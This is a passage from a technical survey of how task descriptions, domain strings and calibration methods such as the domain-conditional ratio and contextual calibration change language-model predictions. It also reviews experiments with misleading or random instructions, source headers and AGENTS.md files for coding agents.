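$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x, \text{domain})}{P(y \mid \text{domain})} = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

The second step assumes that the question already implies its domain. The denominator is the answer's probability after a short fixed string called the domain premise, which is usually the end of the prompt. The premise is "because" or "so" for causes and effects, "? the answer is:" for commonsense questions and "topic:" for news stories. It conveys much less than a line announcing thriller reviews, since it indicates what sort of text comes next but often not the subject.

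Here is the bath question with invented probabilities:

| Answer | After the question | After "? the answer is:" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| puddle | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 30 |
| whirlpool bath | 0.004 | 0.00001 | 400 |
| cup | 0.003 | 0.0003 | 10 |
| coffee cup | 0.001 | 0.00005 | 20 |
| bathtub (not an option) | 0.300 | 0.0006 | 500 |

Plain scoring picks "puddle", but the ratio picks "whirlpool bath" because the question makes that phrase 400 times more probable and "puddle" only 30 times more probable. If "bathtub" were on the list, it would score 500, so two good answers can both score highly.

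Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, point out that the ratio gives a low score to an answer that fits many questions, even where it is correct, because such an answer has a high denominator. They also see no reason in principle why the ratio should select the answer whose wordings have the largest total probability.

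### Results on GPT-2 and GPT-3

Holtzman and colleagues compared the scoring rules without demonstrations on 16 test sets, using eight models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The domain-conditional ratio won or tied on 62.5% of the test sets with the largest model, and on a larger share with the smaller ones. These are base models from 2019 and 2020, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

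| Test set (number of options) | Domain string alone | Plain probability | Average log-probability per token | Domain-conditional ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (4) | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (5) | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| COPA, causes and effects (2) | 56.0 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC-Easy, school science (4) | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag, continuing a passage (4) | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

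The "domain string alone" column helps explain the failures. On ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, the option that is most probable given only the domain string is correct well above chance, so dividing by that probability discards useful evidence. Holtzman and colleagues trace this to how the datasets were made. HellaSwag's wrong endings were generated by GPT-2, and many are strange in any context. Many of ARC-Easy's correct answers read like stock phrases. Removing the prior preference helps most on OpenBookQA, where it is worse than guessing. COPA fits this pattern less well, since its prior is slightly better than chance and the ratio still gains four points.

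The correction did much less to reduce variation across templates. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to label positive or negative, it raised the largest model's mean accuracy over 15 templates from 72.5% to 74.8% but lowered the standard deviation only from 15.7 to 14.0. The standard deviation rose in all seven smaller models. With the 1.6-billion-parameter GPT-2, for example, it rose from 8.2 to 13.3, while the mean rose from 57.3% to 69.8%. Part of the increase in standard deviation may come from scores moving away from chance, where they had little room to differ. But most of the sensitivity to the template remains after the division.

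### Does competition between wordings explain the gains?

Holtzman and colleagues tested their explanation by swapping the context and continuation in COPA. The original task has the model compare two continuations of "The bar closed because". In COPA Flipped, each option becomes the context ("It was crowded so", "It was 3 AM so"), and the model scores the same continuation, "the bar closed", after each. Because only one string is scored, different wordings cannot compete for probability, and plain probability, length normalization and the domain-conditional ratio all give the same answers. If competition had been lowering the accuracy of plain probability scoring, that accuracy should be higher on COPA Flipped.

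Plain scoring's accuracy rose on the flipped version in four of the eight models, stayed level in one and fell in three, including the largest, where it went from 85.2% to 83.6%. The paper's summary, that plain scoring does better on the flipped version, is therefore wrong for the model with the best results. The ratio should in theory score the same on both versions, yet it fell from 89.2% to 83.6%. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this drop to less natural phrasing after the flip. Awkward phrasing could also have hidden a gain for plain scoring, so the test is inconclusive.

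Wiegreffe and colleagues instead give an upper bound on the harm competition can do. If the probability left outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two, no reassignment of synonyms can change the choice. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left, and giving all of it to "puddle" would raise it to only 0.45. In the invented table above, the four options total only 0.014, so competition could easily decide the outcome.

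A prompt can raise the probability a model gives to the answer options without improving its choice between them. Across six models and three benchmarks, putting lettered options in the prompt with one demonstration brought the total probability on those options close to 100%, but accuracy did not rise accordingly. Two base models, OPT 30B and the smaller GPT-3 model curie, were most accurate when the prompt left the options out, which was also when the probability on them was lowest. On MMLU, adding the question to the prompt raised accuracy by 12 points on average, but raised the total probability on the options by only 3.

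The domain-conditional ratio raised accuracy whenever the prompt left out the answer options. It generally lowered accuracy for the two strongest models, both instruction-tuned. The ratio therefore corrects a problem in weaker set-ups, but that problem may not be competition between synonyms, because the same division also removes a bias toward common words.

### Three label biases and contextual calibration

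When the same few labels apply to every item, it is easier to measure that preference directly. In GPT-3, Zhao and colleagues identified three sources of it:

- Majority-label bias is a tilt towards answers that are frequent among the demonstrations. On a fact-completion task with four demonstrations, 50.2% of predictions repeated one of the four answers shown, when only 24.7% should have.
- Recency bias is a tilt towards answers near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and then one negative, the 2.7-billion-parameter model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative.
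- Common-token bias is a tilt towards words that are frequent in the training text. In a balanced set of 14 topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

Together, these biases mostly shift all of a model's predictions in one direction. For one sentiment prompt, raising the probability threshold for "Positive" from 0.50 to 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy, so the model was separating positive reviews from negative ones, but the threshold was too low.

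Contextual calibration estimates the shift without any labelled data. Keep the whole prompt, demonstrations included, and replace the test input with something that has no content, such as "N/A". For one two-shot prompt, GPT-3 rated "N/A" 61.8% positive. Then divide each label's probability by its probability for the empty input:

$$\text{calibrated score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid \text{prompt}, x)}{P(y \mid \text{prompt}, \text{"N/A"})}$$

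A review that the model rates 55% positive scores 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 for "Positive" and 0.45/0.382 = 1.18 for "Negative", so the prediction changes from "Positive" to "Negative". The formula closely resembles the domain-conditional ratio and differs mainly in that its denominator includes the demonstrations, so it reflects the biases they introduce.

With no demonstrations, calibration raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 22.0% to 59.7% on the set of 14 topics and from 43.9% to 73.9% on news topics. It changed almost nothing on SST-2 with eight demonstrations, where the model already scored 95.6%. With a fixed set of demonstrations, calibration also reduced the variation across the 15 SST-2 templates, which the domain-conditional ratio had mostly failed to do without demonstrations. The choice of empty input also affects accuracy. In one comparison on the news task, accuracy was 48.5%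 without calibration, 57.3% with "abc" as the empty input, 64.5% with "N/A", and 66.5% when averaging over three empty inputs.

Contextual calibration can separate the shift a domain description may cause for every input from the shift that depends on the particular input. In the earlier invented example, a line about thrillers raised the share of "negative" for "Asleep within ten minutes." from 0.67 to 0.80. Suppose the share of "negative" for "N/A" is 0.50 with the bare template and 0.60 with the thriller line. After calibration, the review's shares are 0.67 and 0.73, so a little under half of the 13-point rise depends on the review itself. The rest is a shift toward "negative" that the line causes for every input.

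Such a tilt is sometimes correct. "The following are complaints about thrillers." implies that nearly every item is negative, so a model that used this sentence properly would rate even "N/A" as probably negative. Calibration would then divide out the information the description was meant to convey. An experimenter testing such a description therefore needs the uncalibrated probabilities as well.

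### Random words from the domain

An empty input also fails to reveal bias caused by the subject matter. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) gave the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J random English words in place of a tweet, and it showed no preference between "neutral" and "hate". When they drew the random words from a collection of tweets used for detecting hate speech, the probability of "neutral" was 0.05 and that of "hate" was 0.95. The words formed no sentences and the two classes are nearly balanced in the data, so vocabulary typical of the domain was enough to cause this bias.

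Fei and colleagues call this domain-label bias. To measure it, they take the absolute difference in each label's probability between the two kinds of random words, add up the differences and halve the total. If the English words gave an exactly even split, the tweets would score 0.45. Film reviews show hardly any domain-label bias, while detection tasks, such as finding hateful or ironic tweets, show the most.

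Domain-context calibration addresses this by replacing "N/A" with random words from the unlabelled test texts. It draws as many words as an average text contains, repeats this 20 times and averages the resulting label probabilities. It then divides the model's label probabilities for each test input by that average. Scores are in macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each class equal weight. On the hate-speech tweets, with eight demonstrations, GPT-J scored 32.8 without calibration, 36.4 with contextual calibration and 61.2 with domain-context calibration. Adding demonstrations without calibration did not produce a similar gain. Over three sets of tweets, GPT-3's uncalibrated average was 51.5 with no demonstrations, 47.4 with eight and 48.0 with sixteen.

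The same experiments show that label bias can hide the effect of an instruction. Fei and colleagues added a sentence explaining which tweets to label as hateful, ironic or offensive. GPT-3's average score over the three datasets rose only from 47.4 to 47.7 without calibration, but from 61.8 to 68.6 with domain-context calibration. The sentence apparently helped the model tell the tweets apart, but the model's bias towards one label was so strong that few uncalibrated predictions changed. With text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned relative of GPT-3, the instruction raised the uncalibrated score from 58.5 to 64.1 but lowered the calibrated one from 71.9 to 68.1, so whether an instruction appears to help can depend on calibration.

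Choosing labels unrelated to the task, such as "X" and "Y", can avoid domain-label bias. Without calibration, GPT-J did better with these labels than with "neutral" and "hate", but its best result came from "neutral" and "hate" with the bias divided out. A label's meaning provides some useful knowledge as well as introducing the bias.

### Where the corrections still matter

Many evaluations now let the model write its answer, and an evaluator who has only the text has no probabilities to divide. The biases remain in such tests because greedy decoding also starts from the uncorrected probabilities, but they are harder to detect and remove.

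Researchers still regularly use the corrections for base models. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed evaluation standard, compared four scoring rules on 15 base models of up to 70 billion parameters, with "Answer:" as the domain string. For all 15, the ratio was best on OpenBookQA and dividing the log-probability by the number of characters was best on HellaSwag, which matches the split found with GPT-3. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) still applies the "Answer:" correction to OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and the harder part of ARC.

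The ratio seems to become less useful as models grow. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* compared scoring rules in pairs by how clearly each separated a model's results from chance. The ratio won 66% of these comparisons with 2-billion-parameter models and 17% with models of 7 to 9 billion, though only three models were in the larger group. Even with the small models, it was the worst rule for tracking steady improvement during training. For instruction-tuned models, Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend showing lettered options and leaving the probabilities uncorrected.

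Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, found that label bias persists in large models, including Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. They also found that contextual calibration can greatly reduce performance when labels have several tokens. On eight datasets with five demonstrations, it cut the average macro-F1 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama from 54.2 to 15.4. Calibration divides each label's probability by its probability after an empty input. Short labels have high probabilities after an empty input, so the division lowers their scores too much, and the model predicts long labels regardless of the text. Taking the geometric mean over a label's tokens before dividing raised the average to 63.5. However, the uncorrected probabilities did better on the two datasets with only four or five simple labels.

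Calibration is also useful for diagnosis. *TriCalRAG* (2026), a benchmark for finding the causes of computer faults, uses it to check whether label bias explains extremely lopsided predictions. It applies both the empty-input method and batch calibration, which estimates the bias from a model's average prediction over a batch of unlabelled items.

Some researchers have extended the idea to generated text. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the correction to label scores during decoding, in models that fill in masked tokens over repeated passes. In *Diverse Retrieval-Augmented In-Context Learning for Dialogue State Tracking*, King and Flanigan (2023) had a model generate candidate records of what a user had asked a booking system for. They divided the probability of each of the top five candidates by its probability given the task definition and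 demonstrations without the current dialogue. Raising that denominator to a power between 0 and 1 worked better than full division. As with HellaSwag, an answer's probability without the question seems to contain some useful information.

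## Experiments in which a relevant description changes predictions

A string such as "answer:" can shift answer probabilities while conveying almost nothing about the task. Testing whether a description's content matters therefore requires a task where the correct answer depends on that content. An experimenter can build one, for example, by choosing demonstrations that fit two rules equally well and adding an instruction that names one of the rules.

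### Demonstrations that fit two rules

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) used this design on two versions of GPT-3: davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-002, which is instruction-tuned. In one task, the prompt contains eight positive film reviews labeled "1" and eight negative restaurant reviews labeled "0", so the labels could stand for sentiment or for subject. The two rules give different labels for the test reviews. For example, a positive restaurant review should get "1" under the sentiment rule and "0" under the subject rule.

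The instruction asks whether the review comes from IMDB's film reviews or Yelp's restaurant and service reviews, and assigns a digit to each. Si and colleagues compared this instruction with three other changes to the prompt. The table gives the percentage of predictions that followed the subject rule, and the rest followed sentiment.

| Change to the prompt | davinci (base) | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
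| None | 43.9 | 7.6 |
| Instruction to classify by subject | 22.4 | 98.9 |
| Labels that name the subject, such as "movie" | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| Half of the demonstrations fit only the subject rule | 99.7 | 99.3 |
| A sentence after each demonstration giving the subject as the reason | 74.2 | 73.6 |

The instruction almost completely reversed the instruction-tuned model's preference for sentiment, but it shifted the base model in the wrong direction. Informative labels or demonstrations brought the base model to 99%, so it could tell films from restaurants but failed to use the instruction.

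Instructions to use a shallower rule had much less effect. When text-davinci-002 had to choose between sentiment and the length of the review, an instruction to go by length raised the share of predictions that followed length from 1.4% to only 18.9%. Similar instructions raised the share from 0.9% to 15.6% for the final punctuation mark and from 1.6% to 38.3% for the presence of words in capitals. Most predictions still followed sentiment in all three cases.

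Difficulty in detecting a feature may explain some of the failures, but not the result for length, because replacing "1" and "0" with "short" and "long" raised the share of predictions that followed length to 72.3%. One possible case is a task with pairs of sentences, where the alternative rule was whether every word of one sentence also appears in the other. No change to the prompt made the models follow that rule in much more than half of their predictions, and Si and colleagues suggest that word overlap is hard for the models to recognise.

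The experiments had no control with irrelevant text, but they included instructions for both rules in each task, which allows the same kind of check as replacing "thrillers" with "mattresses". The next table gives the percentage of predictions that followed the usual rule in three tasks: deciding whether one sentence implies another, whether a comment is toxic, and whether the answer to a question about a passage is yes. Each percentage is averaged over several alternatives to the usual rule, such as the length or source of the text.

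| Task | Model | No instruction | Instruction for the usual rule | Instruction for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implication | text-davinci-002 | 66.1 | 81.0 | 43.1 |
| Toxicity | text-davinci-002 | 45.9 | 60.1 | 23.0 |
| Yes/no questions | text-davinci-002 | 73.4 | 78.8 | 63.3 |
| Implication | davinci | 31.9 | 33.2 | 34.5 |
| Toxicity | davinci | 45.8 | 45.6 | 46.1 |
| Yes/no questions | davinci | 38.2 | 43.4 | 43.9 |

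With text-davinci-002, the two instructions moved predictions in opposite directions on all three tasks, so the model was using their content. With davinci, they had almost the same effect. On the yes/no questions, both instructions, even the one to ignore the usual rule, raised the share of predictions following that rule by about five points. An experimenter who had tested only the instruction for the usual rule might have mistaken this increase for evidence that davinci was following the instruction.

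The instructions influented text-davinci-002 so much because the demonstrations left the choice of rule open. Averaged over all tasks, an instruction for the alternative rule raised that rule's share by 24.2 points, slightly more than the 21.1 points gained by making half of the demonstrations fit only that rule. The instruction therefore had about the same effect as eight informative demonstrations. Both models are several generations old, so the effects may differ in size in current models.

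### The same numbers from different places

A description can also supply facts that the examples do not contain. In *LLM Processes*, Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024) had language models continue series of numbers. Each prompt lists positions and their values, and the model writes the value for the next position. Sampling many continuations gives a distribution of forecasts.

In one experiment, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters forecast the next 50 steps of a series from two data points, 2.53 at position 1 and 2.21 at position 2. Only the opening sentence of the prompt changed. When it described the numbers as daily temperatures in Montreal in January, in degrees Celsius, about half of the forecast distribution fell below zero. With "May" instead of "January", the forecasts moved above zero. When the sentence described monthly rainfall in Singapore or San Diego, the forecasts followed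 each city's actual seasonal pattern, although the median for San Diego stayed too close to the two data points.

For a series of daily stock prices, all the forecasts were positive. They tended to decline when the description added that the company eventually goes out of business. When another version said the price was zero on day 30, the forecasts reached zero on that day. The model had to connect "day 30" with the first number in each pair and "price" with the second, although no labels in the data identified them.

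Requeima and colleagues compared these forecasts with forecasts from a prompt with no text, but did not test irrelevant sentences. The comparison between January and May is still informative because the two sentences differ in one word. The experiment's weakness is that it only provides plots for a single pair of data points and does not measure the forecasts' accuracy.

Another experiment on house prices measured accuracy. Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, received ten American houses with their prices and predicted the prices of twenty others. Some prompts gave only the latitude and longitude of each house, and others added numbers such as the size of the house and the median income of the area. The added numbers improved the predictions only when each had a label such as "Living Space" or "Number of Bedrooms". Ten examples are too few to work out what seven or eight unnamed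 columns mean, but labels let the model use relationships it learned in training, such as the rough relationship between floor area and price.

Requeima and colleagues also found that forecasts of lynx and hare populations narrowed as the description became more specific. The spread was widest with no text, smaller with a brief mention of the two animals, and smallest with a longer text that named the famous Hudson Bay dataset and explained how the populations move together. The descriptions may have worked partly by prompting the model to recall this dataset from its training text.

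Llama responded to a single opening sentence, whereas base GPT-3 failed to follow instructions. The models differ in age and size, but the texts they were given also differ in style. A line announcing daily temperature measurements from Montreal might well appear above a column of numbers on a web page, while the instructions to GPT-3 read more like directions to a person labelling data. Neither experiment can show how much the style of the text matters, because neither varied it while keeping the content fixed.

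### Source headers in the training text

Researchers can test the effect of resemblance to training text more directly by adding descriptions to the training text. The idea goes back to CTRL (Keskar and colleagues, 2019), a model whose training documents began with codes for properties such as their source. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained models on web documents that began with a line giving the site's address, such as Wikipedia's. They included the addresses for the first 90% of training and left them out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without them. A model that always had the addresses in training averaged 50.3% on ten benchmarks when tested without them, compared with 55.7% for a model trained the ordinary way.

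They then wrote a web address for each benchmark, often an invented one, and put it at the top of that benchmark's test prompts. A set of science questions, for example, got the address of a non-existent site called "factquizmaster". With five demonstrations in the prompt, the addresses raised the average score of a header-trained model with 1.6 billion parameters from 56.7% to 57.2%, and that of a model with ordinary training from 55.7% to 55.8%.

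These gains are small. With 1,000 questions per benchmark, the standard error of a ten-benchmark average is about half a point, and Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. The effects were larger without demonstrations, when they gave the header-trained model the address of either 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, or Fact Monster, a trivia site:

| Address in the prompt | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
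|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| 4chan | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| Fact Monster | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

All four scores rose with the Fact Monster address and fell with the other, as the sites' content implies. The largest gap between the two addresses was 7.3 points, on CommonsenseQA. The experiment had no control address unrelated to the questions, such as a gardening shop's, so it is unclear how much of the Fact Monster gain any respectable site would produce.

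Headers also affected the models' free writing. Starting with Wikipedia's web address made the text from both models less toxic, according to an automatic classifier, and the reduction was greater in the header-trained model than in the ordinary one. An ordinary model can therefore respond to a source header in free writing even when the same kind of header barely changes its benchmark scores.

Training with headers also speeds up learning. The header-trained model matched an ordinary model trained on 50% more text. This benefit doesn't depend on what the addresses mean. When Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a random string, so that documents from the same site still shared a header, the average score was the same, 56.7%. For training, headers only need to group documents together. Steering with the invented quiz site, however, works only because its name is made of meaningful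 words, since nobody could write a suitable random string for a new site.

Other studies suggest that headers help only in some cases. *Beyond URLs* (2025) compared several kinds of metadata and found that fine-grained information sped up training, but coarse labels made no noticeable difference. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages and found that headers in training improved results on tasks with long prompts but not on those with short ones. The paper's explanation is that a model that is usually given the source gets worse at inferring hidden properties of a text from a few words.

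### A domain description in an image classifier

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced the image classifier CLIP. CLIP converts an image and a set of captions into lists of numbers, then answers with the caption whose list is most similar to the image's. For a dataset of cats and dogs, the paper used the caption template "A photo of a {label}, a type of pet," in which "a type of pet" is a fixed domain description. The description changes only the captions that CLIP compares with the image. This is not in-context learning, because CLIP does not take on a task from a prompt or predict an answer from preceding text.

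The example shows two ways a template can help. First, it can clarify an ambiguous label, since "boxer" can mean a dog or an athlete and "a type of pet" indicates the dog. Second, it can make a label more like the internet captions CLIP was trained on, which are seldom a single word. Even a template that doesn't name a domain does this. On ImageNet, a large set of everyday images, "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy by 1.3 points over the bare label.

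That general template is a partial control for the pet version, since it adds a natural caption without naming the domain. A stricter test would replace "a type of pet" with an irrelevant ending of the same form, such as "a type of aircraft". Radford and colleagues used the aircraft ending only on aircraft images, and found that it helped there too.

### Steerability after instruction tuning

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) found in *Spectrum Tuning* that instruction tuning often makes models harder to steer on tasks without a single correct answer, so the improvement that the GPT-3 results suggest may not be general. They collected more than 90 such tasks, including predicting how a particular person will answer the next survey question. Doing this well takes what they call in-context steerability, which means using new information in the prompt to override what the model would otherwise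 predict.

One study compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, giving each a description of the task and some examples. Accuracy was significantly lower after instruction tuning in 35 of 76 comparisons and significantly higher in only 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting which chatbot replies a person prefers, which is close to what instruction tuning optimises. But on ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, instruction tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

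Those prompts always contain a description and at least one example, so the results do not show what the description contributed. A second experiment varied the two separately. It used 22 writing tasks with many valid answers that a program can check. For each task, Sorensen and colleagues generated 100 outputs and counted how many were valid and distinct. The table gives the average over the three model families.

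| Model | Description only | Three examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | 11.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum-tuned (see below) | 36.7 | 42.1 | 49.2 |

With only a description, the base models produced valid outputs less than 20% of the time. Adding the same description to three examples gave them seven more distinct valid outputs. Perhaps the examples made the format clear, so the description could help with the content, as a partial description did in the regression example. For instruction-tuned models, adding the description to the examples made almost no difference.

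Instruction-tuned models do use descriptions, since more than 70% of their outputs were valid even when they were given only a description. Their counts are low because they keep repeating the same few answers.

The difference between base and instruction-tuned models is clearer in tests where a description implies a whole distribution of answers. Sorensen and colleagues ran such tests on seven datasets, mostly of human opinions and ratings but including one of random draws from an urn. They gave each model a description and a question, then compared its answer probabilities with the true distribution using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence averaged 0.083 for base models and 0.228 for instruction-tuned ones. The instruction-tuned models did worse in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, all except Llama on the urn task.

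The measure is calculated only from the probabilities of valid answers, rescaled to sum to one. Before rescaling, base models put only about half of their probability on valid answers, while instruction-tuned models put nearly all of it there. Instruction tuning thus seems to make a model better at using the information about which answers are allowed, but worse at using the information about how likely each one is.

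Spectrum Tuning trains a base model on descriptions, each followed by many outputs from the same source. The model is trained to predict only the outputs, and the description is omitted a fifth of the time. On new tasks from other sources, the trained models put over 90% of their probability on valid answers and had an average divergence of 0.069. On the urn task, their average divergence was 0.035, compared with 0.085 for the base models. Models in the coin-flip experiments made little use of a stated probability, and the urn result suggests that suitable training can correct much of this.

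The new tasks use the same format as the training data, with marked fields for the description, input and output, so the gains may depend partly on that familiar format. Sorensen and colleagues did not test irrelevant descriptions.

### Description files for coding agents

Programmers now write domain descriptions for coding agents, which are language models that can read files, run commands and edit code. Many software projects contain a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that describes the project and sets rules for working on it, and the agent receives this file with each task. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether such files help.

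Four agents attempted 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written a file. On average, the agents solved 59.6% of the tasks with no file, 57.8% with a file generated by a language model, and about 62% with the developers' own. Neither kind of file differed from no file by a statistically significant amount, though the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. On another 300 tasks from well-known projects, generated files lowered the success rate by half a percentage point. Generated files also raised the cost of running the agents by 20% or more on both sets of tasks.

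The files did change how the agents worked. With a file present, agents ran more tests, searched and read more of the code, and used project-specific tools more often. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it did not. Part of that gap probably reflects differences between projects, since a project whose file mentions uv is likely to use it elsewhere too. But on the same tasks, agents also used such tools more with the file than without it.

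An agent can follow a description closely without solving more tasks. The files often contain an overview of the project's structure, but agents with a file took about as many steps to reach the code they had to change as agents without one. One model, GPT-5.1 mini, took longer because it searched for the file and reread it, sometimes repeatedly, even though the text was already in its prompt.

Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that generated files mostly repeat what an agent can read in the project's documentation. To test this, they deleted the documentation after generating the files and reran three of the agents. The generated files then improved success by 2.7% on average and outperformed the developers' files. This is good evidence that such a description helps when it supplies information the agent can't get elsewhere, although the gain is modest even then.

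Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result with two newer agents on 17 tasks. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without a file and 55.6% with one, while Codex passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. The experiment is too small to rule out a useful effect, since it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference. Khatri also found that the attempts that came closest to passing failed because of mistakes in design or implementation, not because the agents lacked a fact that the file could have supplied.

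One file contained a useful warning that the project's full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner, an effect that a success rate would not show. Khatri found this pattern after the fact in five tasks, so it needs confirmation.

Neither study gave agents a file of the same length about something else, so some of the extra cost could come from processing any long file. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a study of rules for coding agents, cites an experiment closer to such a control, in which randomly sampled rules did about as well as rules people had selected.

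## Tests with misleading, irrelevant and random descriptions

Any added line can change a score, so experimenters test a description by keeping its form and replacing its content with something wrong, irrelevant or random. If the model was using the content, its score should fall.

### Instructions for the wrong task

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, ran the best-known test of this kind. Models had to decide whether one text implies another, answering "yes" or "no". Each template put different words between the two texts:

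| Template | What stands between the texts |
|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as" |
| Extremely misleading | "is the sentiment positive?" |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes for soup stock |
| Null | Nothing |

Models learned as fast with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones, at every number of examples from 4 to 256. Some models learned more slowly with certain kinds of misleading template, but the kinds differed from model to model. GPT-3, with 16 examples in its prompt, benefited from having some text between the sentences, but the meaning of that text hardly mattered. It did about equally well with instructive, irrelevant and misleading templates, and fell below 50% only with null templates, which have no such text.

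Only T0++, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, tested without examples, did significantly better with instructive templates than with every other kind. But it scored 78% both with a proper instruction and with a template that contained the question of whether the text was grammatical. All the texts are grammatical, so a model that answered that question correctly would have scored about 53%.

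The answer words had a larger effect than the templates. With 32 examples and a fixed instructive template, reversing "yes" and "no" lowered the median accuracy of the small model ALBERT by 22 points. Irrelevant or misleading templates with "yes" and "no" often did much better than instructive templates with arbitrary answer words such as "cat" and "dog".

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Apart from GPT-3, the models had at most 11 billion parameters, and when Webson and Pavlick gave them examples, they did so by fine-tuning. Those experiments therefore measure how quickly a model trains, not in-context learning. GPT-3 did get its examples in the prompt, but 16 examples already show what the task is, so even an ideal predictor would gain little from a description. Without examples, GPT-3 was barely better than chance whatever the template. This criticism applies less to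 the result for T0++, which was given no examples.

### What people do with the same prompts

Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested Webson and Pavlick's assumption that people would do badly with irrelevant instructions. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, they gave such prompts, without examples, to people recruited online and to four instruction-tuned models. With a remark about Middle English between the two texts, people chose the right answer for the implication task 79% of the time, and the models did so 67 to 83% of the time. Two texts followed by a choice of "yes" or "no" are apparently enough to suggest the implication task. A good score with an irrelevant sentence therefore doesn't show that the model failed to understand the sentence.

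Misleading instructions are more informative if the task they describe and the intended task have different answers. Webson and colleagues chose their texts to ensure this. In one item, the first text says that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe, and the second says that a female rabbit is a buck. The correct answer is "yes" if the prompt asks whether the texts share many similar words, but "no" if it asks whether the first implies the second, so the response shows which task the reader was doing.

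People mostly did the task they were given. When the prompt asked whether two texts had the same meaning, they never gave the implication answer, whereas T0++ and GPT-4 always did, and GPT-3.5 did 60% of the time. Across all ten misleading instructions, however, GPT-4 came closest to the human pattern, with results that varied a lot between instructions. Each misleading instruction had only five items, so the figures for individual instructions are rough.

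### Random words in place of instructions

Shivagunde, Lialin and colleagues (2024), in *Deconstructing In-Context Learning*, corrupted each of four prompt components in turn: the task description at the top, the inputs of the four demonstrations, their labels, and a short inline instruction repeated after every input, such as "Which emotion is expressed in this tweet?". They tested ten models on ten datasets, with 100 questions from each. An answer to a classification question counted as correct only if it matched the label exactly.

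The table shows average scores for six of the models. In the middle column, random English words of the same total length replace both the task description and the inline instructions.

| Model | Demonstrations only | With random words | With real instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-xl (1.5 billion parameters) | 28.1 | 40.4 | 40.7 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 34.9 | 41.5 | 42.6 |
| OPT-30B | 38.3 | 40.5 | 45.6 |
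| OPT-30B, instruction-tuned | 49.0 | 49.8 | 67.7 |
| Llama-2-70B | 49.1 | 48.2 | 64.5 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 48.8 | 52.7 | 63.4 |

Random words produced nearly all of GPT2-xl's gain but none of Llama-2-70B's 15-point gain, which depended on real instructions. Tests on small models alone would have suggested that the meaning of instructions doesn't matter.

The results for individual datasets suggest that the random words, which were repeated before each label, helped GPT2-xl by marking where a label belongs. On COPA, where the model has to label a sentence as a cause or an effect, its accuracy was 20% with demonstrations only and 50% with either random words or real instructions. Chance is 50%, so at 20% the model was often writing something other than the two labels. On the five datasets with two labels, GPT2-xl scored 44 to 53% with random words and 47 to 60% with real instructions, so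 it had mostly learned the form of an answer but not how to choose the right one. On news stories with four topics, though, random words raised its accuracy from 33% to 54%, well above chance. The model seems to have already been able to sort these stories by topic, but needed help giving its answers in the correct form.

Performance depended on repeating the random words. When they followed the test input but none of the demonstrations, every model's average fell below 2%. Adding random words to just one of the four demonstrations brought the averages back to between 22% and 42%.

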